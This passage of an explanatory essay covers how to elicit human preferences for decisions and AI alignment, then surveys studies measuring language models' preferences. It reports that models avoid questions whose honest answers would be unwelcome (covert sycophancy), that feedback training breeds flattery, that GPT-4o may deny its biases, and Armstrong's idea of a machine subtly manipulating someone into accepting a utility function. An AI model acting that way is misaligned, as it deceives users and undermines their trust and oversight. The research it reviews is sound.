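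The effect on general principles is less clear. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw the cases in one order accepted that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference. But philosophers who had read Drop were more likely than those who had read Push (32% versus 22%) to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them at a distance. So a person who forms a principle soon after considering a vivid case should probably reconsider the principle later.

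Nadia can apply this to the Neanderthals by thinking about isolated human tribes first on one day and about chimpanzees first on another. If she objects to the mining company's plan both times, she can give that judgement some weight. If her view about letting the Neanderthals vote changes with the order, she should go back to her reasons or postpone that part of the question.

### Choices that change what a person prefers

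Some choices are difficult to judge in advance because they change the preferences the person will later judge them by. Armstrong considers someone who says she would save her money if she were poor, but who would actually spend it. Her prediction is wrong, but it expresses what she now thinks a poor person should do. Her actual preferences in poverty might also depend on whether she lost her money through illness, alcoholism or a bad investment. Armstrong concludes that neither her present nor her future preferences are obviously the right guide.

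Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish changes that come from learning something from more fundamental ones. If Nadia loses interest in the bank because she learns that it pays less than she thought, she still wants what she wanted before. A child who wants to be a firefighter but grows up to want to be a tax accountant may have changed more deeply. Strohmaier and Messerli also count forming a preference where someone had none as preference change, as Nadia might do after a month at the university.

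In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise, as tasting a durian for the first time does, and also change what she cares about. Paul imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire says it is wonderful, but no human can know what it is like, and the vampires' enthusiasm may only show that becoming a vampire changes what people enjoy. She thinks having a first child is similar. If someone without children can't know what being a parent would be like for her, she can't compare its value with that of staying childless, at least if she means to decide by imagining how each life would feel.

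One reply is that Nadia can treat her ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, suggests assigning probabilities to the values the experience might have. Suppose Nadia values a childless life at 60. She learns that of 100 parents who once felt as she does, 70 are glad they had a child and 30 regret it. If being glad is worth 90 and regret is worth 10, parenthood has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66. Paul objects that someone who decides this way replaces her own point of view on her future with statistics about other people. But people often rely on others' experience when they have none of their own, and doing so seems wiser than ignoring the evidence.

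The change in preferences is harder to deal with. The figure of 66 comes from people who already have children. Suppose Nadia's present self, who likes her life as it is, values parenthood at only 40. Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to each of a person's present and future selves. If her present self gets weight *w* and her future self gets the rest, parenthood scores 40*w* + 66(1 − *w*). A childless life scores 60 for any *w*, since she would value it the same in the future. Parenthood scores higher only if *w* is below 6/26, or about 0.23.

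The calculation makes the disagreement precise but does not settle it, because Nadia cannot learn from experience what *w* should be. It also compares numbers between selves with different preferences, which raises the same difficulty as comparing utilities between two people. Her choice of *w* is a meta-preference about how far her present self should defer to someone she may become.

Paul herself suggests that Nadia could ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become, rather than whether she would enjoy it. Elizabeth Barnes replied in 2015 that someone who doesn't want children can reasonably decide against them without knowing what parenthood would be like. Such a person may care about her present projects and not want to become someone who has stopped caring about them.

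Which of these suits Nadia depends on what she prefers now. If she has no settled view about children, becoming a parent would fill a gap in her preferences, and she can reasonably go by her curiosity. If she firmly doesn't want a child, Barnes's reply seems right. The prospect of later being glad she had one is a reason to check whether she has misjudged parents' lives, but it doesn't oblige her to adopt the preferences parenthood would give her.

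## Building a utility function or eliciting more first

Nadia's adviser now has a file of her answers. One of them gave pay a weight of 0.625 and commuting a weight of 0.375. Other answers conflict, and Nadia still can't say how the university compares with the bank. The adviser could fit a utility function to the existing answers and start recommending jobs, or ask more questions. Researchers who want AI systems to act on people's preferences face the same choice, with more at stake if they fit the wrong function.

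### The case for asking first

A utility function summarises preferences already found, as the bank's 0.6 summarised Nadia's answer about a lottery. We can't get such numbers from arguments for the axioms. Suppose the money-pump arguments succeed, and every rational person must satisfy all four axioms. Nadia could still rank her three jobs in any of six orders, even if we exclude ties, and in each order the middle job could have any utility between 0 and 1. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people can use expected utility theory to work out how to pursue their preferences, but not how much to value an animal's life or when to give up equality for efficiency. They add that even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function.

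Fitting a function too early can also hide things a person cares about. Suppose a tobacco company offers Nadia $58,000 with a 25-minute commute. The adviser's weights give this job a score of 0.91, far above the 0.625 of the two jobs she found equally good, but she turns it down at once. An adviser who trusted the function might treat her refusal as a careless answer. Asking her why would reveal that she won't help sell cigarettes, which nobody had thought to ask about. Stuart Armstrong, who favours building utility functions, similarly warns that the search for an elegant function could be dangerous if people sacrifice genuine preferences to get one.

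If Nadia's preferences contain a cycle or a gap, every utility function will get at least one comparison wrong. She can then follow the function against her own preference, which seems pointless, or follow her preference, in which case it isn't obvious why she needed a function.

### The case for building one

One answer is that Nadia can't consult her preferences about everything. The adviser needs about 25 comparisons to rank ten jobs, then eight lottery questions to place the other jobs on a scale between the worst and the best. If Nadia satisfies the axioms, these 33 or so answers determine her preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over the ten jobs. Even if she occasionally breaks an axiom, a function that is usually right may serve her better than working out each choice from scratch.

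Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize utility functions but accept part of this. They point out that a bare list of comparisons between possible futures would take up enormous space and give little guidance in a new situation. Any practical alternative to a utility function also has to be compact.

Trying to build a utility function exposes conflicts too. The adviser can't assign numbers to Nadia's three jobs while her preferences form a cycle, so the attempt reveals the cycle. A function also makes trade-offs explicit, so she can dispute them. She may never have noticed that she was willing to give up $12,000 a year to save an hour a day. Similarly, the adviser learned about her objection to the tobacco job only after she contradicted a confident prediction based on the function. So it makes sense to build rough functions early, provided that the adviser treats them as guesses and revises them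 when she disagrees.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that another reason he looks for a utility function is that he wants something stable over time, which matters for AI systems that can rewrite themselves. A machine that considered replacing its utility function would judge the replacement by its present function, and would usually expect a machine with different aims to do worse by that standard. A machine with cyclic preferences lacks this stability, because whatever it settles on, it prefers something else. Armstrong also expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather construct a stable version deliberately than let them drift until they settle.

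This is a reason to give such a machine a utility function, but it doesn't show that any person has one. It also makes careful elicitation more important, since a stable machine would keep its designers' mistakes. The argument is weaker against gaps in preferences than against cycles, because Thornley and Petersen have described agents that leave some options unranked without accepting sure losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard gaps as a possible safety feature, because a machine with no preference about which task it was given would have no reason to manipulate its users into giving it easier work.

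Jeremy Gillen replied to them with an example in which an agent acts as though it has filled a gap. In one version of it, Nadia can't rank the bank against the university, but at the university she would rather have a good laboratory than a bad one. Before she chooses, she will learn which laboratory she would get, and there is a 90% chance it will be the good one. If she then tosses a coin to choose between the two employers, she has a 50% chance of the bank, 45% of the good laboratory and 5% of the bad one.

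She can do better by planning ahead. If she takes the bank whenever the laboratory is bad, and four times in nine when it is good, her chance of the bank is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 50%. But her chance of the good laboratory rises to 50%, and she never gets the bad one. She now always chooses the bank over the bad laboratory, as if she preferred the bank. In Gillen's original example, a machine switches itself off after bad news for the same reason. Zhi-Xuan answered that Thornley had already acknowledged cases like this as a limitation. The example gives Armstrong only some support, because Nadia still chooses randomly between the bank and the good laboratory.

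### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Armstrong published a plan for turning one person's preferences at one time into a utility function. He starts with partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect, within the person's own mental picture of them. For example, someone may wish she were rich instead of poor, or want to avoid an alley for fear of a mugging. Armstrong admits that counting these mental comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption. The assumption avoids the result he proved with Mindermann because that result concerned behaviour alone, and these comparisons take place inside the person's mind.

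Armstrong would collect further partial preferences with one-step hypotheticals and weight each by how strongly the person holds it. The method then groups similar preferences and generalises them to every possible situation. For example, a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere. Next, it normalises the results (puts them on a common scale), multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong thinks this deals with most contradictions, because people can usually satisfy both of the conflicting preferences to some extent. Someone with both altruistic and murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

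Finally, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern, but don't automatically override them. For example, a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

Suppose Nadia has three partial preferences that bear on the hospital and the bank, and each scale runs from 0 for the worse job to 1 for the better:

| Partial preference | Weight | Hospital | Bank |
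|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Earning more | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| Impressing old classmates | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

The bank wins by 0.55 to 0.45. But Nadia wishes she cared less about impressing people. If this meta-preference is strong enough to cut the third weight to 0.05, the bank's score falls to 0.40 and the hospital wins.

Normalisation can change the result just as easily. Suppose the hospital pays $52,000 and the bank pays $60,000. On the adviser's earlier scale, which ran from $40,000 to $60,000, the hospital would score 0.6 for pay instead of 0. With the original weights, it would then beat the bank by 0.66 to 0.55 before the adviser applied any meta-preference. Both scales are acceptable, but a weight has a definite meaning only for a particular range. Armstrong considers normalising by a general rule or by the trade-offs people make in their own mental pictures.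 The second seems better, but it requires more elicitation, because the adviser would have to ask Nadia how much pay she would give up to help more people.

The method is meant to drop wishes based on false beliefs, like Lonnie's wish for milk, and keep the aims behind them. It doesn't remove cruelty, so a bigoted person's utility function would still be bigoted.

### Objections to the synthesis

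Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to generalise partial preferences. Wei Dai objected that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend that preference to all possible situations, because he couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having such an experience. He thought this was a very hard philosophical problem, that people approach such problems by doing philosophy, and that nobody yet understands how they do it well enough to teach it to a machine.

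Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this yet. He said the problem belonged to an earlier stage of his plan, which works out what the concepts in a person's mental pictures refer to. Moving the problem to an earlier stage does not resolve Dai's difficulty. More questions about familiar people wouldn't necessarily help either, because Nadia may be certain that her brother is conscious but have no view on whether a computer copy of him would be.

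Charlie Steiner argued that the utility function an AI system computes is part of its model of the person. Once the designers have fixed the model and the method for extracting values from it, there is no further set of "actual preferences" for the system to check its result against. In his view, the designers can only try to model people as people want to be modelled. Armstrong said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one.

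Steiner seems right about the complete function, which covers countless situations that the person has never considered. But the adviser can still check individual predictions. When Nadia turned down the tobacco job, she contradicted the function's prediction, and her answer didn't depend on the adviser's model of her. Steiner's point becomes stronger as more of the function's predictions concern situations she couldn't be asked about.

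In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Steiner adds that much of the difficulty is hidden in eliciting the partial preferences. To extract them, a machine must identify both what someone prefers and her mental picture of the situation. He compares the plan to drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He also doubts that people are reliable about meta-preferences, since they often recommend principles that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Nadia might sincerely say that she wants a simple set of values, without realising that it would leave out her brother.

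Another difficulty is that the function describes a single moment. Armstrong suggests averaging over a period, but a short period gives too much weight to passing urges, and a long one gives others more time to manipulate the person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction, so a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Many people also see moral growth as part of who they are, and Armstrong finds it hard to include that growth in a function designed to stay the same.

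People may also reject the utility function built for them. Armstrong expects that if a machine told someone "this is what you really prefer", she would almost inevitably answer "no!" He suggests involving her in building the function, and even that a machine with a safe enough function might subtly manipulate her into accepting it. A reader made the good objection that people who discovered this would trust the machine less and rebel more. Manipulating her could also hide a mistake, because her "no" might be the only sign that the synthesis had left something out, as it was with the tobacco job.

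### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Armstrong and most other researchers on AI alignment are wrong to start from preferences. If we say that Nadia prefers the hospital, we say only that she ranks it higher, not why. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health. Without knowing Nadia's reasons and values, nobody can predict how her preferences would extend to new options in ways she would endorse.

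They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards. She then tries to weigh the standards against each other, which may work in one context and fail in another. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps. For example, someone may be unable to rank staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty against moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A single utility function would have to weigh that freedom against material security, whether or not she could.

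Reasons do help with new cases, as they did with the Neanderthals. We can predict from Nadia's reason for refusing the tobacco job that she would also refuse a job at an advertising agency whose main client makes cigarettes.

But preferences matter even if they come from something deeper. An adviser could know all of Nadia's reasons and still not know how she weighs $8,000 against 50 minutes a day. As defined here, a preference already takes her reasons into account, so asking about those reasons is part of finding out what she prefers.

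There is some evidence that alignment researchers neglect the question. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. However, they drew only on papers that cite four influential works on training models with human feedback, so their sample may overstate how common this is. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes a practical problem with relying on preferences, which is that training on people's judgements of a model's answers often produces flattery. People may like a flattering answer when they read it but still not want an adviser who flatters them.

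Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that such standards can conflict in the same way as personal values. An assistant that should be both honest and kind may face a case in which neither standard clearly outweighs the other. The paper also predicts that preferences will remain important because data about people's behaviour is so plentiful, though it agrees that such data can't reveal a preference where none exists. Negotiation wouldn't replace elicitation, since somebody would still have to find out which standards people accept and how they would settle conflicts between them.

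### When to stop asking

Some elicitation should come first because the content of any utility function depends on it. But Nadia doesn't need to finish eliciting preferences before she uses a function, and she could never finish. She needs to know whether another answer could change her decision.

A reader of Steiner's post suggested finding all the reasonable generalisations of a person's answers, making up cases where they conflict, and asking the person about those cases until the remaining generalisations mostly imply the same actions. Steiner doubted that people could answer reliably about far-off futures, so the procedure is better suited to ordinary choices.

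Suppose Nadia has two offers. The first pays $60,000 with an 80-minute commute, and the second pays $52,000 with a 30-minute commute. If *w* is the weight on pay, the first has the best pay and the worst commute on the adviser's scales, so it scores *w*. The second scores 0.6 for pay and 50/60, or about 0.83, for commuting. The first is therefore better if

*w* > 0.6*w* + 0.83(1 − *w*)

which is true only if *w* is more than about 0.68. The same comparison in dollars is easier to picture. The second offer costs her $8,000 a year and saves 50 minutes, so it is better if she values a minute at more than $160.

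| Weight on pay | Value of a minute | Better offer | Advantage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $273 | Second | $5,636 |
| 0.65 | $179 | Second | $974 |
| 0.676 | $160 | Tie | $0 |
| 0.75 | $111 | First | $2,444 |

Nadia's answer to the matching question gave a weight on pay of 0.625, but she may not have been sure of it. Suppose she says that a job with a 20-minute commute would be as good as the first offer if it paid somewhere between $43,600 and $49,200. Her weight on pay then lies between 0.55 and 0.65. The second offer is better throughout that range, so a more precise weight would not change the recommendation, and the adviser can stop asking questions.

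If Nadia says the salary could be as high as $53,300, her weight could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75, and either offer might be better. The adviser should then ask another question about the trade-off, one whose answer will show which offer is better. A job paying $50,400 with a 20-minute commute ties with the first offer exactly when her weight is at the threshold. If she would take that job over the first offer, her weight is below the threshold and she should accept the second offer. If she would rather have the first offer, she should accept it. A question about $46,700 would be less useful because it tests whether her weight is above or below 0.6, and if it were above, the adviser would still not know which offer was better.

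Before stopping, the adviser should check that the result doesn't depend on the model's assumption of linearity. If cutting the commute from 80 minutes to 50 gives Nadia 70% of the benefit of the whole cut to 20, the threshold rises to about 0.69. If it gives her only 30%, the threshold falls to about 0.66. The recommendation stands because both are still above 0.65. The adviser should also ask whether anything besides pay and commuting matters to her, since the adviser couldn't have learned of her objection to tobacco from any weight on pay.

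The adviser can sometimes stop even when the range includes the threshold. If Nadia's weight lay between 0.66 and 0.69, the wrong choice would cost her less than $600 a year by her own standards, which may not be worth another interview. The range may also stay wide however many questions the adviser asks, because she has no settled way to compare money with time, and more questions might only lead her to invent one. Levi's rule for incomplete preferences would then allow her to take either offer.

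An answer that is precise enough for one decision may be too vague for the next. Suppose a third offer arrives with a salary of $56,000 and a 60-minute commute. It pays $4,000 less than the first offer and saves her 20 minutes, so the threshold is $200 a minute, or a weight of 0.625. The range of 0.55 to 0.65 was narrow enough before, but it contains this threshold, so the adviser needs to ask her again if she has to choose between these two jobs.

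## Finding out what AI systems prefer

Nadia's adviser had to ration questions, because each one took up her time and could influence her next answer. Neither problem arises with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times, each time in a new conversation, so that no answer influences the next. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for about $800. But it is less clear whose preferences the answers reveal than it was with Nadia.

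### One model, many characters

Developers first train a model to continue all kinds of text, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can still play other characters. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as various American politicians. Its answers as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. A preference could therefore belong to the trained model as a whole, to the assistant it usually plays, or to the character it plays in response to a particular prompt.

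Most researchers test the assistant, since that is what people use, and leave open whether it has a mind. Wang and colleagues count any disposition to choose one thing over another as a preference. Hausman allowed that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this sense. An assistant has such a preference only if its choice stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as listing the options in a different order. Deciding which changes shouldn't matter requires a normative assumption. For example, telling the model to answer as Donald Trump should presumably change its answers, but adding a typing error should not.

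### How to run a test

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its AI assistant would rather summarise reports or sort invoices. A careful test has six steps:

1. Ask the assistant to choose between the two tasks, in both orders.
2. Repeat each version at least ten times in new conversations, because models normally pick their words partly at random.
3. Reword the question, change the labels from "A" and "B" to "1" and "2", and translate it.
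4. Allow "no preference" as an answer in some versions.
5. Make the choice cost something, for instance by requiring the assistant to do the task it picks.
6. Ask it separately what it likes doing, and compare the answer with its choices.

The second step has a shortcut. Before a model picks a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for every word it might use. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read preferences from the gap between the two answers' scores. Under the usual settings, a gap of 1.39 means odds of 4 to 1, so one run is enough to measure an 80% preference that would otherwise take many samples to estimate. The shortcut works only for one-word answers, which Buchanan and Foster compare to a person's quick associations. A model that reasons before it answers may choose differently.

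### When position looks like indifference

Three imaginary assistants show why the order of the options matters. Each answers ten times in each order.

| Assistant | Picks summaries when listed first | Picks summaries when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers summaries | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Picks at random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |

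The third assistant chooses by position, so its answers don't show how it would treat the two tasks if position had no effect. Anyone who sees only the averages will conclude that the second and third assistants are both indifferent.

Mazeika and colleagues average the results from the two orders, arguing that a model forced to choose may always pick "A" to convey indifference. GPT-4o, for example, picked "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They also found that a utility function fitted models' choices better after averaging.

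The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depended on more than position. It is weaker evidence that "always A" means indifference, because position might bias every answer in the same direction but change the choice only when the preference is too weak to outweigh it. Averaging would improve the fit in that case too.

The difference matters because averaging can hide a real preference. Suppose that without any effect of position, an assistant would pick summaries 73% of the time, a difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Being listed first adds 3 and being listed second subtracts 3. The assistant then picks summaries 98% of the time when they come first (1 + 3 = 4) and 12% of the time when they come second (1 − 3 = −2). The average is 55%, which looks close to indifference. Wang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the effect of position separately, which would recover the original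 difference of 1. If an assistant always picks the first option, though, its answers are consistent with any preference too weak to overcome the effect of position. The tester then has to improve one option until the choice switches, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the car.

### Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices were consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select which pairs to ask about, mainly those whose order was still uncertain.

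They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances are 2, it falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%. Unlike the Bradley–Terry formula, this one can represent a model that is steady about kayaks and erratic about poverty.

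The fitted utilities better predicted the choices of more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Cycles also became rarer, making up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and these estimates were more accurate in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

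These results are evidence against the idea that a model's answers are unrelated opinions. They are weaker evidence that the model has a value system, because many of the comparisons are easy. The list of outcomes includes $10, $500,000, the discovery of a new species and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. A model could rank these consistently just by knowing what people usually want. Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but a model trained to give firm answers might be decisive about options it has no settled way to compare.

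Wang and colleagues provide a check on the trend in newer models. They had models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between questions to answer. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. However, the count used only one randomly chosen order for each pair of questions, and a model that always picked the first option would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Without the six models that followed position most strongly, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. When the choices were between realistic work tasks, the correlation without such models was −0.25 and not significant.

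Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone could exploit the model. But the filtered figures are more relevant to whether capable models have more settled preferences about the tasks themselves, and for work tasks those figures leave the answer uncertain.

### Ten lives for one

The most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* concern exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

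*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

Two quantities are worth the same if their utilities are equal. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This is roughly the rate they report for GPT-4o. They also report that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that it may deny favouring any country if asked outright.

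This kind of exchange rate depends heavily on *a*, which measures how much the model's choices change with the number of lives. If *a* were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would imply a rate of about 100 to 1. A model that slightly favoured one country, but whose choices hardly changed with the number of lives, would appear to value one life there as much as millions elsewhere. The same calculation would make people who offered about $80 to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000 appear to hold equally extreme values.

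The prompt's wording may also make a model's choice depend on both its beliefs and its preferences, as Tony's choice of pizzeria did. The prompt presents each option as an observation and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. A model might therefore treat news that people survived in some country as evidence about how many were in danger there.

### Small changes of format

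Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the claim about countries directly. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, using two scales. The first had four points, each favouring one side or the other, and produced a ranking much like the earlier study's. The second had a neutral point in the middle. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries, so all 11 came out equal.

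They found similar instability elsewhere. They gave 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, and changed only whether the answer options started or ended with "very important", or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values. Telling the model that it was a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager significantly changed the results for a different three.

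Mazeika and colleagues had checked their own results by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels and burying the questions in long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. The two sets of findings are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues changed how the questions were presented but always forced a choice between two outcomes, while Khan and colleagues varied what counted as an answer. A correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes can also stay high even if preferences between closely ranked outcomes, such as lives in two countries, reverse.

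Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to the form of the question. This seems right about the exchange rates, but it doesn't make the forced choices meaningless. A model with no leaning should come out near a tie once the orders are averaged, and GPT-4o didn't. Together, the forced-choice and five-point results suggest that GPT-4o leans towards some countries when it has no neutral answer, but doesn't express this leaning when it has one. A hospital that used the model to rank patients without allowing ties should therefore worry about the forced-choice result, even if it found the five-point result reassuring.

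A "No preference" answer doesn't prove that GPT-4o values the lives equally either, since developers may well have trained it to answer that way. The small-bonus test that distinguished Nadia's indifference from a gap in her preferences would help here. If GPT-4o values ten lives in one country the same as ten in another, it should prefer saving eleven people in either country to saving ten in the other. If it still answers "No preference", it is declining to compare the lives rather than judging them equal.

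### Choosing a task and then doing it

All the choices so far were hypothetical. In three experiments, Wang and colleagues required each model to carry out the task it chose. In the first, a model chose between doing a task on *n* items and doing it on twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Comparing tedious and creative tasks with equally long outputs separates a dislike of tedium from a dislike of long answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.2 all chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. Across the 20 models, this difference between tedious and creative tasks tended to be larger in more capable models.

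In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, most of them real questions from the website Quora. In the third, they chose between work tasks from 44 occupations and began the one they picked. (The researchers cut them off after a few hundred words to save money, but the models didn't know this would happen.) All 20 models avoided questions that called for ethical judgements or product recommendations. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, by an average of 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess. At that difference, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one at the baseline level only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model spares the user's feelings by answering something else. The size of the effect is uncertain because the models labelled the questions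 themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels.

Nearly every model's favourite category was the one Wang and colleagues call leisure. They first let the models write about anything they liked, and 84% of the 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. They then had a language model write questions that would elicit similar essays, and mixed these with real questions. The models almost always preferred the generated questions, which fits the idea that models prefer the kind of writing they produce when they can choose the topic. But the models also preferred well-written questions, and a question written by a language model is probably tidier than one typed into Quora, so the quality of the writing may explain some of the preference.

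Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments that pay people according to their choices. The comparison holds only in part, because people who must live with their choices care what happens to them and so have a reason to choose what they want. A model has such a reason only if it cares which task it does next, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out. Still, a bank that wants to know which work its assistant will avoid learns more from watching it avoid work than from asking it about an unrelated subject such as kayaks.

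### Letters in four rooms

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said with what they did. They asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 hundreds of times what they would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Sonnet 3.7 tended to name AI and creativity. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of 20 letters. One room held letters about the model's stated interests, one held coding problems, one held repetitive tasks, and one held criticism of the model.

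In a second condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2. In a third, the favourite room paid 2 coins per entry and the room of criticism paid 20. These are the average numbers of letters each model read per session, over ten sessions:

| Model | Free choice: favourite / criticism | With costs: favourite / criticism | With rewards: favourite / criticism |
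|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Given a free choice, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named, but Sonnet 3.7 barely did. Opus 4 kept its preference in all three conditions, though only narrowly when criticism paid more.

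Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have driven visits to the favourite room towards zero, so the visits that remained suggest a strong preference. But the models started with 200 coins and could read everything in all four rooms by paying once for each, which cost 42 coins in total. A model that understood the rules therefore had no need to economise. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often misunderstood them. The coins also had no other use. When Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the room of criticism and collected about 1,150 coins per session, it may have taken the coins as a hint about what the researchers wanted. A better test would charge for each letter and let the model spend its coins on something it had already chosen in other tests.

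Agreement between a model's words and its choices is good evidence when the two measures don't share errors, but here they might. A model that tends to drift towards the topic of consciousness in any open-ended text will both name that topic and pick letters about it. This tendency is a stable disposition, which is all Wang and colleagues mean by a preference, but it doesn't show that the model consulted its preferences when it answered.

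How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends on whether it may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in general with their choices in described situations. When models could give a neutral answer to the general questions, the match improved substantially, because weak preferences dropped out. When they could also give a neutral answer about the situations, many consistently answered "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The situations were imaginary, so the "revealed" preferences in such studies are closer to what economists would call stated preferences.

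### Developers' own tests

Anthropic tests the task preferences of its Claude models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Wang and colleagues describe the cards for Claude 4, from 2025, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, from 2026. These cards relate the models' task choices to five features: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

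Such tests can show how preferences change from one Claude model to the next, but not whether a preference is unique to Claude. Claude is also trained for the first two features, so a preference for harmless and helpful tasks partly confirms that the training worked. Wang and colleagues found the same two preferences in all 20 of their models. Tedium and unwelcome truths also made a large difference in their experiments, but neither is among the five features. Developers may find more surprises if they also test features that nobody trained for.

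Anthropic has acted on this kind of research. In 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end abusive conversations, citing its work on model welfare as the reason.

### Can a model report its own dispositions?

Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's wellbeing, with 42 statements on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Scores can range from 42 to 294. Claude Opus 4 averaged 178. When they asked it to answer in a code block, its average rose to 204, an increase more than five times the usual variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 after it read an unrelated conversation between two people on a park bench, and to 236 after it was told to dislike cats.

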